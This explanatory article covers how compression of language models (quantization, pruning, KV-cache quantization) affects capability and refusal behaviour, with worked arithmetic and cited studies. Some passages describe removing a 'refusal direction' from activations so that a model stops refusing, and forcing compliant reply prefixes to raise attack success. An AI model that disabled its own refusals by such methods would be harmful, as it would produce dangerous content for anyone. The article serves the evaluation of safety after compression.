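# Measuring whether compressed language models keep their capabilities and their alignment

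## What does compressing a language model change, and what should stay the same?

A large language model consists mostly of weights, which are billions of numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns a prompt into a reply. Developers usually release models at 16 bits per weight. Compressing a model means making a smaller copy of it, by storing each weight with fewer bits, deleting some of the weights, or training a smaller network to imitate the larger one. The main reason to do this is to save memory. At 16 bits per weight, OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, takes up 350 gigabytes (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023, *AWQ*), more than the 192 gigabytes that Nvidia's B200 data-centre chip holds. A smaller copy is often faster too, because a chip serving a single user spends most of its time fetching weights from memory rather than doing arithmetic.

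The model that was evaluated is often not the copy that people run. Kaya (2026) writes in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, often made by a third party with a single command. Such a copy is about a quarter of the original's size and nearly as capable, and capability is usually all that anyone checks. Kurt (2026) writes in *Which Quantization Should I Use?* that most users of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary hardware, load compressed files. Some publishers of these files are large. Constellation Research quotes a 2026 report by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, which ranks Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-tune builds, as the third-largest source of derived models there. Yet the site has no standard field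 that marks a model as compressed, so *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what makes models popular on Hugging Face, had to search names and tags for strings such as "gguf" and "4bit".

A build is one compressed copy of a model, made by one method with one setting. Its original is the uncompressed model, usually stored at 16 bits per weight.

### Rounding a weight

Quantization means storing numbers with fewer bits, which limits each number to a few allowed values. Four bits can distinguish sixteen values, such as the integers from -8 to 7. Weights are mostly small fractions, so the method also needs a scale to convert between fractions and integers. It divides each weight by the scale, rounds to the nearest integer and stores the result. When the model runs, the program multiplies the stored integer by the scale. With a scale of 0.1, four example weights change as follows.

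| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Stored integer | Weight in the build | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 3.1 | 3 | 0.3 | -0.01 |
| -0.12 | -1.2 | -1 | -0.1 | +0.02 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | -0.04 |
| -0.80 | -8 | -8 | -0.8 | 0 |

The scale is the largest absolute weight in the group divided by 8, here 0.80 / 8 = 0.10. Q4_0, one of the older llama.cpp formats that Kurt describes, does this for blocks of 32 weights, with one scale per block. Smaller blocks take more storage because each scale uses bits of its own, but they limit the damage from outliers. If the last weight were -8.0 instead of -0.80, the scale would have to be 1.0, and the other three weights would all become zero. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) explain that a weight matrix is split into blocks so that an outlier affects only its own block.

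If a weight lies within the grid's range, its error is at most half a step, which is 0.05 in the example. If the errors are spread evenly between minus and plus half a step, their variance is the squared step divided by twelve. Each additional bit roughly halves the step, which cuts the variance to about a quarter, so going from 8 bits to 4 multiplies the variance by roughly 256. This fits *LQ-LoRA* (2023), which reports that simple rounding works well at 8 bits but runs into difficulty at 4 and below.

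Each layer multiplies its weights by its inputs and passes the sum of the products to the rest of the network. If all four inputs are 1, the original weights give -0.57 and the rounded ones give -0.60, which is close. If the third input is 10 instead, the original weights give -0.21 and the rounded ones still give -0.60. Nearly all of that error comes from the third weight, the smallest in the group, because its input is large.

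### How people make builds

Round-to-nearest, the procedure in the table, uses only the weights. People still use it at 4 bits when the groups are small enough, and it is the default in mlx-lm, the toolkit Kaya used to make most of the builds in the study.

GPTQ (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) runs a few samples of text, called the calibration set, through the model to find rounded weights that keep each layer's output as close as possible to the original. It minimises ‖WX − ŴX‖², where W is the layer's original weights, Ŵ the rounded weights and X the layer's inputs. It rounds the weights in a fixed order, and after each rounding it adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the error. Frantar and colleagues compressed a model of 175 billion weights to 3 or 4 bits per weight in about four hours on one chip.

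AWQ uses its calibration text only to see which inputs tend to be large. It protects the weights that multiply those inputs, about 1 per cent of all weights, by multiplying them by some factor before rounding and dividing their inputs by the same factor. In the example, the third weight could be doubled to 0.08 and its input halved to 5. The weight then rounds to 0.1 instead of 0, the sum comes to -0.10, and the error shrinks from 0.39 to 0.11. Lin and colleagues tried this doubling on Meta's OPT-6.7B at 3 bits. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell from 23.54 under plain rounding to 11.92, compared with 10.86 for the original model. A factor of four did slightly worse than a factor of two, because the enlarged weights began to increase the rounding step for neighbouring weights.

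Lin and colleagues also object that GPTQ can overfit its calibration text and lose quality elsewhere, whereas AWQ takes only averages from that text. Lin and colleagues draw their calibration text from pretraining data, which is ordinary writing, and neither method singles out the weights that a model needs to refuse harmful requests. Bhandari and Wade (2026) raise a similar doubt in *Steering Under Compression*, where they say that only experiments can show whether methods that protect what matters for accuracy also protect the internal structure that controls behaviour.

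GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, and k-quants are the newer family of formats inside it. They group 256 weights into a super-block, split that into smaller groups, and often quantize the scales as well. A name like Q4_K_M gives the nominal number of bits per weight, the family, and a size variant (small, medium or large). The nominal number is approximate, as Kurt puts Q4_K_M at about 4.5 bits per weight, and in Kaya's builds it came to 5.00.

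INT8 means 8-bit integers. The best-known version, from *LLM.int8()* (2022), uses them for more than 99.9 per cent of the values and keeps the few dimensions with very large numbers at 16 bits. NF4 is a 4-bit format whose sixteen allowed values are closer together near zero, because the weights of a trained network roughly follow a bell curve centred there. Dettmers and colleagues placed the values so that the format would use each about equally often, and called it information-theoretically optimal. *NF4 Isn't Information Theoretically Optimal (and that's Good)* (2023) disputes this. Once scaled by the biggest weight in their block, weights in large blocks cluster more tightly around zero than those in small blocks, so the best sixteen values depend on the block size.

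Pruning sets weights to zero or removes whole parts of the network. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, so to remove half the weights in the example it would drop 0.04 and -0.12. Wanda, a more recent method, multiplies the size of each weight by the size of its typical input and drops the weights with the lowest scores. If the third weight's typical input is 10, the four scores are 0.31, 0.12, 0.4 and 0.8, so Wanda keeps 0.04 and drops 0.31 and -0.12. Pruning is rougher than quantization even in this small example, because deleting 0.31 changes that weight by six times the largest possible rounding error. Chhabra and Khalili (2025) test both pruning methods alongside quantization in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

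Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student has its own weights and often a different architecture, so an evaluator can't compute an error weight by weight and has to compare the two models' behaviour instead.

Another method compresses the KV cache and leaves the weights unchanged. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. For every earlier token, each layer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which it reuses at each new step. These stored keys and values are the KV cache. The cache grows with the conversation, and at hundreds of thousands of tokens it takes up most of the memory, so engineers quantize it too. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026), the weights stay at 16 bits and only the cache is quantized. The cache has to be quantized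 while the model runs, because keys and values depend on the prompt, whereas the weights can be quantized once after training (*Kitty*, 2025).

The choice of which numbers share a scale also matters in the cache. According to *KIVI* (2024), certain channels of the keys (fixed positions in the list) hold large numbers token after token, so it is better to give each channel its own scale. Using one scale per token instead made the error in the attention scores almost five times as large. The values show no such pattern, and for them one scale per token works better. Cache quantization also complicates testing, because two servers can run the same weight file and still answer differently if their cache settings differ.

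### What post-training adds

Chat models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of text. It can then continue almost any document, but it doesn't reliably help people or decline requests until post-training teaches it to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. Direct preference optimization trains on the same sort of comparisons without first modelling people's preferences. Post-training also gives the assistant its tone and teaches it to refuse harmful requests, and developers may also use it to try to make the assistant honest and fair to different groups of people.

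Xu and colleagues describe refusal as "a behavior, not a likelihood". A small change in likelihood can determine whether a model refuses. Suppose that, given a harmful request, the original model assigns a probability of 0.52 to a first word that opens a refusal and 0.48 to one that opens a helpful answer, and that compression swaps the two probabilities. If the most likely word is always chosen, the original refuses and the compressed model gives the harmful answer. Yet the log-probability of the refusing word has dropped by only 0.08, and a perplexity test would average that drop over all the tokens of some reference text, which probably contains no harmful request.

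Real models may refuse many requests by a much wider margin, in which case a small change from compression would not undo those refusals. The number of requests near the boundary between refusing and complying varies by model, and a likelihood score on ordinary text does not measure it.

### Directions inside a model

Some researchers look for the effects of compression in a model's activations as well as in its replies. Activations are the numbers the model computes while turning a prompt into a reply, and unlike the weights, they change from one prompt to the next. At each layer, the model computes a list of activations for every token, typically several thousand numbers long, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Compression alters the weights, so the same prompt produces slightly different points in a compressed build.

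Harmful and harmless requests tend to produce activations in different regions. The simplest description of the gap is the difference of means, which is the average activation over many harmful requests minus the average over many harmless ones. Researchers call this difference the refusal direction. For example, in two dimensions, suppose two harmful requests produce activations at (5, 5) and (5, 7), and two harmless ones at (1, 3) and (3, 1). The averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2), so the difference is (3, 4).

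Chhabra and Khalili follow a method that Andy Arditi and colleagues published in 2024. They use 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to compute a candidate refusal direction at every layer and at several token positions. They then use 32 more requests of each kind to choose the candidate that does best in two tests. Removing it should stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

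Adding a direction is plain addition. The harmless request at (1, 3) moves to (4, 7), into the neighbourhood of the harmful ones. Taking a direction away means subtracting from a point whatever part of it lies along that direction. One first shrinks (3, 4) to length 1, which gives r = (0.6, 0.8), and then computes

x′ = x − (r · x) r

where r · x is the sum of the products of matching entries. For the harmful request at (5, 5) that sum is 7, so one subtracts 7 times (0.6, 0.8) and arrives at (0.8, -0.6). The same operation takes the harmless request at (1, 3) to (-0.8, 0.6). Both points now have a component of exactly zero along the refusal direction, so a later layer that relied on this direction to tell the two requests apart no longer can.

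The same arithmetic works for other behaviours. Bhandari and Wade build one direction from pairs of positive and negative texts and another from pairs of long-winded and terse texts, and add them while the model writes. A direction used this way is called a steering vector, and the steering coefficient is how much of it is added.

Researchers mostly compare a direction in a compressed model with the one in the original by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. This is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two lengths. If the original's direction is (3, 4) and the compressed model's is (4, 3), the result is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. Two directions at right angles, such as (3, 4) and (-4, 3), score 0. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two random directions nearly always score close to 0, so even a score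 of 0.3 indicates more similarity than chance would produce.

Cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors. A compressed model whose direction was (6, 8) would score 1 against an original with (3, 4), even though the gap between harmful and harmless requests had doubled. The score also doesn't measure the position of any individual request or how later layers process it.

### Two kinds of retention

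Capability retention is how much of the original model's language and task ability a compressed model keeps. Alignment retention is how well it keeps the behaviour that post-training gave the original, such as refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Both are measured by comparing the compressed model with its original on the same prompts and under the same conditions.

In figures from Bhandari and Wade, compressing Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B to NF4 lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 91.1 to 87.7 per cent, a loss of 3.4 points. With the same compression, Mistral-7B fell from 54.5 to 36.5 per cent, a loss of 18 points. Most of the gap between the two compressed models already existed between the originals.

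An absolute alignment score can also mislead because a change in behaviour may look like an improvement. Kaya tested Meta's Llama-3.2-3B on jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests worded to get around a refusal. The original model complied with 45.0 per cent of them and its 4-bit build with 34.8 per cent, so the build would look safer in a table of attack success rates. But the build's refusal rate on a set of benign requests that read like jailbreaks was also 5.7 percentage points higher. Its behaviour has drifted from the original's, whether or not the change is desirable.

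By this definition, if the original model never refused anything, a compressed build that never refuses anything has perfect alignment retention. Finding out whether the original behaved well requires evaluating it separately.

Sometimes the original model is unavailable for comparison. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) measures changes against each model's 16-bit version where there is one, and otherwise against the most precise version in the study. This is a sensible compromise, but if the substitute is itself compressed, the results leave out any change between it and the original.

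A build also can't be expected to reproduce its original's wording. In Kaya's experiments, even the 8-bit builds, which predicted reference text almost exactly as well as their originals, wrote different replies to most prompts. Compression should preserve the substance of the reply, such as whether it gets a sum right, answers a harmful request, or answers a harmless one.

These studies use "alignment" more narrowly than most writing on AI safety, where it often includes what goals a system would pursue over the long run and whether it would deceive the people in charge of it. Kadadekar tests refusal, resistance to jailbreaks, truthfulness and social bias, all in single exchanges, and lists privacy leaks, strategic attacks over several turns and prompts in languages other than English among the things not tested. Other studies also measure toxicity. Xu and colleagues go further than most,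 with some adversarial conversations of several turns and models of up to 72 billion weights, but they still mainly score whether the model refuses. Most of the models studied are small. Kaya's three have 3 to 4 billion weights, and Kadadekar's largest are in the 7-billion class. None of these experiments gives a compressed model a long task to see whether it pursues different goals from the original model or hides what it is doing.

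## How is retained capability measured?

The cheapest test of a build runs an ordinary text through it and records the probability it gives to each token that actually comes next. Perplexity turns those probabilities into one number:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log p(wₜ) )

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, and p(wₜ) is the probability the model assigns to token t given all the tokens before it. Lower scores are better. A model that gave every token a probability of one in ten would score 10.

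The average inside the brackets is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Adding x nats to the average multiplies the perplexity by e^x, so a rise of 0.005 nats per token multiplies it by about 1.005. The default 4-bit builds that Kaya tested raised the average by 0.038 nats on Llama-3.2-3B and 0.144 on Qwen2.5-3B, multiplying the perplexity by about 1.04 and 1.15. If the original model had a perplexity of 8, these three rises would take it to 8.04, 8.3 and 9.2.

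Two perplexities are comparable only if the text, context length and software are the same. In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) report a perplexity of 6.45 for the original Llama-3.1-8B on Wikipedia text, 8.12 for its 8-bit build and 8.35 for a 4-bit one. Taken at face value, these figures mean that going from 16 bits to 8 raised log-perplexity by 0.23 nats, while going from 8 to 4 added only 0.03. Kaya's 8-bit builds raised it by at most 0.002 nats, so Rababah and colleagues most likely tested the originals under different settings from the builds.

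Averaging also lets errors cancel. Suppose the original gives two successive tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.6, and the build gives them 0.9 and 0.4. Both products are 0.36, so both perplexities are 1.67. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) showed an extreme case by adding random noise to the log-probabilities of Llama-2-13B-chat. Perplexity stayed at 5.70 throughout, while the share of tokens in the text that were the model's first choice fell from 61.3 to 21.5 per cent. They aren't sure that compression behaves like random noise, but the token-by-token differences they plotted for real builds were also roughly symmetric around zero.

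### KL divergence from the original

Perplexity uses only the probability of the token that came next. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the original's whole distribution p with the build's distribution q:

KL = Σ p(v) × log( p(v) / q(v) )

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and testers average the result over all positions in a text. Suppose the original gives three candidate words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the build gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. If the text continues with the first word, perplexity doesn't change, but the KL divergence is 0 + 0.122 − 0.081 = 0.041 nats. The divergence at each position is zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so a change at one position can't cancel a change at another. In the noise test above, KL divergence rose from 0 to 5.67.

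The method needs no answer key, because both models read the same text, but it does need a lot of storage. *QDA* (2026), which describes AI agents that design quantization schemes, puts the size of the original model's full distributions at 0.21 to 0.56 terabytes for each set of reference texts. Its evaluator therefore keeps the 128 most likely tokens at each position and combines the rest, which lowered the estimated divergence by at most 0.4 per cent on nine builds. Rounding errors can also affect the calculation. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) found that the standard function in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, is least reliable for the builds closest to the original.

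Models with a very small KL do seem to keep their capabilities. In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026), researchers added increasing amounts of noise to models and tested them on reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, code and retrieval. Accuracy held while KL stayed below 0.01, then fell roughly linearly as KL rose. The evaluator in QDA measures KL on reasoning that the original model generated, and it ranked 82 per cent of pairs of builds in the same order as accuracy did.

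The ordering gets much worse among good builds, which people usually choose between. In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) scored 28 builds of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B on tasks that included coding, mathematics and tool use. Across all the builds, higher KL was associated with lower scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86. Among the builds nearest the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, and neither differed significantly from zero. Perplexity did no better. The result is partly circular because the researchers set the cutoff for "nearest" where the correlation stopped being significant. The sample was also small, with only 16 or 17 builds of each model inside the cutoff. The researchers are affiliated with ByteShape, which publishes quantized models, including one in the comparison. The finding is still plausible,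 because KL measures how much a build differs from the original, not whether the differences help.

Compressed models with the same KL divergence from the original can differ widely in accuracy. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026), two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B each had a KL divergence of 0.10 nats from the original model on school mathematics and changed nearly the same share of tokens. The copy pruned by magnitude lost 33.3 points of accuracy, while the copy pruned with Wanda gained 4.8.

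KL values from different reports are also hard to compare. On mathematics, most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence, whereas on ordinary prose the divergence is spread out. Felicio measured 802 compressed or artificially disturbed copies of 19 models and compared pairs that clearly differed in how many top-choice tokens they changed. Ranking by KL put 0.2 per cent of pairs in the wrong order within one model and one text, and 10.8 per cent across models and texts.

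Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions, got only 1.3 per cent of those pairs wrong. It is 0.1 in the three-word example. The share of top-choice tokens that changed was typically 1.05 times the total variation, so an average of 0.1 means that about one top-choice token in ten would change.

### Accuracy, and the answers that change underneath it

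Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. Many multiple-choice tests don't require the model to generate text. For MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the test program runs each question through the model once and compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. When the options are whole phrases, the program computes the probability of each phrase, adjusts for length and picks the highest. On GSM8K, the model writes out a solution and the program checks the final number. An early mistake can make the rest of the solution wrong, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Tests without generation miss these compounding errors, as well as the effects of anything applied only during generation, such as a steering vector.

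Whichever way the program scores answers, the total can hide a lot of movement. Here is a made-up test of 100 questions.

| | Build right | Build wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Original wrong | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

An original model and its compressed version can both score 70 per cent even though 20 answers have changed between right and wrong. Dutta and colleagues called these changes flips and proposed reporting the share of answers that flip. Their definition leaves out cases where one wrong answer replaces another. Including those cases would have raised the overall count on MMLU by about 43 per cent.

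"Accuracy Is Not All You Need" evaluates six quantization schemes on chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families, with 6 to 70 billion weights. Accuracy mostly stayed within a percentage point of the original model's. Flips, the share of answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, reached 13.6 per cent on MMLU, and only GPTQ with 8-bit weights kept them close to zero. Flips rose with the KL divergence between the original and quantized models' outputs, with a rank correlation of 0.98 on MMLU.

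Gains nearly match losses, even though a random change should spoil more right answers than it repairs. Dutta and colleagues explain this with the margin, the gap in probability between a model's best and second-best options. On MMLU, the original Llama-2-70B-chat had an average margin of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so its wrong answers were easier to change. The 4-bit bitsandbytes version changed 5.0 per cent of the right answers and 13.2 per cent of the wrong ones. By their figures, about half of the changed wrong answers became right, more than the third expected by chance. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) supports this explanation with newer models, finding that flips concentrate where the original's confidence is low.

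The same pattern appears in quite different tests. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports 74 flips in 1,170 science questions for a GPTQ build of Llama-2-7B. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) gives paired results for 67 Polish-language tasks in which models use software tools. The shares below are calculated from the published counts and percentages.

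| Study | Comparison | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutta and colleagues | Llama-2-70B-chat, 16 to 4 bits, MMLU | 3.2% | 2.4% | −0.8 points |
| Dutta and colleagues | Same build, GSM8K | 8.7% | 9.6% | +0.9 points |
| *Certifying Compressed Language Models* | Llama-2-7B, GPTQ, ARC-Challenge | 3.7% | 2.6% | −1.0 point |
| *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* | 7B model, 8 to 3 bits | 10.4% | 11.9% | +1.5 points |
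| *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* | 7B model, 8 to 2 bits | 31.3% | 1.5% | −29.9 points |

The Llama build flipped more than three times as many answers on the written GSM8K solutions as on MMLU, but its GSM8K accuracy went up. At 2 bits, nearly all the flips on the Polish test are losses, which shows real damage. Nikolić and colleagues express a build's score as the original's score plus (number of flips) × (2f − 1) / (number of questions), where f is the share of flips that are gains. KL tracked the number of flips fairly well, even among their best builds, but it tracked f poorly.

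Some flips have nothing to do with lost capability. *Chinese Decision* (2026) compared 8-bit builds of its single-pass decision models with the originals on 307,900 decisions. Accuracy changed by at most 0.018 points, although between 948 and 1,240 answers changed in each direction. In a smaller check, switching only the software changed as many top choices as switching only the precision, 0.83 per cent in both cases. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* tested two other models and found that changing the software had less effect than 8-bit quantization. The effect of software evidently depends on the set-up, so the original and the build should run on the same software.

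To test whether flips (individual answers that change after compression) matter when overall accuracy holds, Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade replies to open-ended, two-turn prompts. Llama-2-70B-chat scored 7.43 out of ten, while its 8-bit and 4-bit bitsandbytes versions scored 7.06 and 7.02, although both were within a point of the original on MMLU. The lower scores could reflect damage that MMLU doesn't detect, but much of the drop could also be noise in GPT-4's grading. Dutta and colleagues attribute another result to that noise, in which two compressed versions of Llama-2-13B-chat beat the original by about 0.3.

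### Correctness Agreement

Rababah and colleagues propose another question-by-question measure, Correctness Agreement. It is the share of questions that the original and the build both answer correctly, which is 60 per cent in the example above. It can't exceed the lower of the two accuracies or fall below their sum minus 100 per cent. If both models score 70 per cent, it can be anywhere from 40 to 70 per cent.

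One study tested four models with 3 to 8 billion weights in eight llama.cpp formats, ranging from 8 bits down to 2. It used three multiple-choice benchmarks, scored in one pass. For Llama-3.2-3B on ARC, a set of school science questions, agreement was 57.3 per cent at both 8 bits and 4 bits (the Q4_K format). It fell to 55.2 per cent at 3 bits and, more sharply, to 50.2 per cent at 2 bits.

The highest agreement in the study, counted as the share of questions both models got right, is 68.2 per cent, for a 6-bit build of Mistral-7B on ARC. The other 31.8 per cent includes questions both models got wrong, so it is not the share of decisions that flipped, as Rababah and colleagues take it to be. The flip rate is the sum of the two models' accuracies minus twice the agreement, which here is 80.8 + 71.0 − 136.4, or 15.4 per cent.

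Even 15.4 may be too high. Mistral's accuracy on ARC drops from 80.8 per cent in the original to 71.0 in the 8-bit build, while Vicuna-7B's rises from 59.4 to 69.9. Eight-bit rounding rarely changes accuracy this much elsewhere, so this again looks like a difference in test settings. The third benchmark, Winogrande, has two options per question, and the models score around 50 per cent on it. Two models guessing independently would both be right 25 per cent of the time, and the reported agreement of 26 to 33 per cent is not far above that. The comparisons among builds are the more reliable part of the study.

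### Losses that an average can hide

Most standard benchmarks use short English questions. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) tested five Llama and Qwen models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and on writing biographies and stories. It compared five quantization methods on 9,700 examples. On average, the models lost less than a point with the two 8-bit methods. With the 4-bit methods, they lost 1.8 points (AWQ), 2.7 (GPTQ) and 6.9 (NF4).

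The NF4 average combines very different results. On ONERULER, a 26-language test of finding a fact planted in a long text, Llama-3.1-70B lost 59 points with NF4, while Qwen-2.5-72B gained 0.6. Losses grew with input length and were larger outside English. NF4 models lost 14 points on average in other widely used languages, while no 4-bit method lost more than 4.6 in English.

A score can also drop only slightly because the original model was already close to chance. On NoCha, where models judge claims about whole novels, the originals scored about 30 per cent, and guessing would score 25. On the biography test, most of the decline came from replies that contained no checkable claim. These made up 29 per cent of replies from the original Llama-3.1-70B and 52 per cent from its NF4 build, so part of the apparent loss of knowledge is a greater tendency not to answer.

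Models that reason at length before answering can also fail by not finishing their reasoning. Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, compressed Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B to 2 bits with GPTQ and allowed up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the 8B model's score fell from 92.4 to 17.2 per cent, and it finished its reasoning on only 23.6 per cent of problems. Some traces looped without finding an answer, while others found one but kept checking it until the tokens ran out. The 32B model lost little on the easier GSM8K, falling from 95.8 to 93.3 per cent.

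A low token limit makes this damage hard to see, because it cuts the loops off early. When Alimaskina and colleagues raised the limit from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens on a set of graduate-level science questions, the original Qwen3-32B became more accurate, while the 2-bit build wrote more without becoming more accurate. In the group of tests where reasoning became unstable but didn't collapse, average length grew from about 1,800 to 12,200 tokens, and the 2-bit builds were about four times slower than the originals. A program that detected loops raised the 8B model's MATH-500 score to 74.2 per cent, either by accepting an answer the model had already reached or by rerunning the problem at 16 bits. Because of those reruns, the score partly measures the original model.

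Accuracy counts all wrong answers the same, even though some are much closer to being right. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) checked where the right word ranked among all next words when Llama-3.1-8B had to recall a fact. The right word usually slipped a few places but stayed near the top at 4 bits, and it fell to a rank in the thousands at 2 bits. Copying some of the original model's activations into the compressed version did much to restore the right answers at 4 bits but did little at 2 bits.

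In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) tested 11 compression methods on three models with 8 to 9 billion weights. Their main test was PopQA, which groups factual questions by how well known the subject is. For each group, they measured retention by dividing the compressed model's accuracy by the original's. Models were still most accurate on well-known facts after compression, but those facts usually had the lowest retention. With 4-bit quantization, each group's retention stayed within 5.3 points of overall retention. With pruning that removes a fixed number of weights from every small block, retention for rare facts was 22.7 to 39.5 points above overall retention.

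This doesn't mean that compression preserves rare knowledge. The original models were about 30 points less accurate on rare facts, so a few newly correct lucky guesses can raise the ratio a good deal. On a second benchmark, Head-to-Tail, the loss rates showed no such consistent order.

The flips are perhaps more worrying. Even mild compression, such as 4-bit GPTQ, made 22 to 35 per cent of previously correct PopQA answers wrong. The median confidence in these new errors was about 0.4 to 0.6 after calibration, which adjusts confidence to match how often answers are right. The original Llama got only 26 per cent of the questions right, so this confidence was higher than a typical answer justified. A standard calibration score can improve as a build collapses, because confidence and accuracy both drop to nearly zero. Wu and colleagues also found that answers to bias questions shifted in opposite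 directions, and the shifts cancelled out in the total.

### How much a good score guarantees

A good perplexity guarantees only that a build still predicts similar text well on average. Low KL or total variation supports the stronger claim that the build's predictions stay close to the original's on the text tested. Felicio proves that a model's top choice can change only if the total variation at that token is at least half the original's margin, the gap in probability between its top two tokens. If the original gives those tokens 0.8 and 0.1, the margin is 0.7, so a total variation below 0.35 rules out a change. The guarantee covers one token at a time and requires both models to have the same preceding text, which is no longer the case once the build has written a different word.

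Accuracy is the only one of these metrics that directly measures success at a task, but measuring it precisely takes many questions. If a build and its original have the same underlying accuracy, the standard error of the difference between their scores is roughly the square root of the number of flips, divided by the number of questions. With 20 flips in 100 questions, that is 4.5 points, so a build that scores the same as its original could still have lost almost nine points of underlying accuracy. A margin of error of one point requires about 7,700 questions if 20 per cent of answers flip, or 1,900 if 5 per cent do.

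A low flip rate is good evidence that a build can replace the original on similar questions, though it will also keep most of the original's mistakes. A high flip rate is only a warning, because the build may have gained as many correct answers as it lost. Correctness Agreement shows how much of the original's success survives if the reader also knows both models' accuracies. A build that looks intact on short questions by these measures may still fail on longer inputs, other languages or longer reasoning.

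## How is retained alignment measured in a model's behaviour?

A tester sends the same harmful requests to the original model and the compressed one, then labels each reply to check whether the compressed model still refuses as the original did. The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model refuses. The example below uses a made-up test of 100 harmful requests.

| | Build refuses | Build complies | Total |
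|---|---|---|---|
| Original refuses | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Original complies | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

The original refuses 80 requests and the build refuses 78, a net shift of −2 points. The flip rate, the share of all requests whose label changed, is 14 per cent. The conditional flip rate, the share of the original's refusals that became compliance, is 10 per cent (8 of 80).

A developer who wants to know how much more harmful material the build will produce overall needs the net shift. The conditional flip rate matters more to a developer who checked that the original refuses particular requests and needs the build to refuse them too. This rate leaves out the six changes in the other direction, so it can't be negative, and almost any change to the weights will raise it above zero. In one of Kaya's tests, 8-bit builds changed the label of 3 to 10 per cent of prompts without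 a detectable change in the overall rate. The conditional flip rate is also unstable when the original rarely refuses. If the original refuses only five requests and two flip, the rate is 40 per cent.

Xu and colleagues use this measure in their study of the KV cache, which covers 1,894 prompts. Mistral-7B lost 15.2 per cent of its refusals with a low-bit cache. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 30.3 per cent with an 8-bit floating-point cache in vLLM, a program for serving models. That was roughly 150 times the rate under simulated 8-bit rounding with evenly spaced values, which must therefore have been about 0.2 per cent. Random label changes can't explain the 30.3 per cent loss, because the rate under simulated rounding was so low.

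The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils. Some replies neither refuse nor help, so this rate and the refusal rate may not add up to 100 per cent. Kaya's judge sorts replies into complying, partly complying, not complying and incoherent, and the first two count as harmful.

The rate also depends heavily on the attack. The original Qwen2.5-3B complied with 1.6 per cent of 562 harmful requests, and its 4-bit build complied with 4.3 per cent. When Kaya forced the first eight tokens of each reply to be the start of a compliant answer, the rates rose to 18.0 and 24.2 per cent. On a different set of jailbreak prompts, without forced tokens, the 4-bit build complied slightly less often than the original, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which prompts, attack and judge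 were used.

### Why harmless requests belong in the test

Results on harmful requests alone can mislead. A compressed model that refused every prompt would have a perfect refusal rate on harmful requests, and one that wrote gibberish would have an attack success rate of zero. Testers therefore also send harmless requests and measure over-refusal, the share of these that the model declines. The usual test set is XSTest, whose safe prompts sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

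A build that refuses more of both harmful and harmless requests has become more cautious in general, and one that refuses fewer of both has become more compliant. A build that refuses more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones has become better at telling them apart.

The harmless requests should resemble the harmful ones in style. Kaya's 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B refused more of the benign requests written like jailbreaks than the original did, but about as many safe XSTest requests (16.8 per cent against 17.2). On XSTest alone, the build would have seemed to resist jailbreaks better without refusing more harmless requests. Qwen3-4B's refusals of jailbreak-styled benign requests fell from 21.0 to 12.4 per cent, while its XSTest rate barely changed.

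### Toxicity, truthfulness and bias

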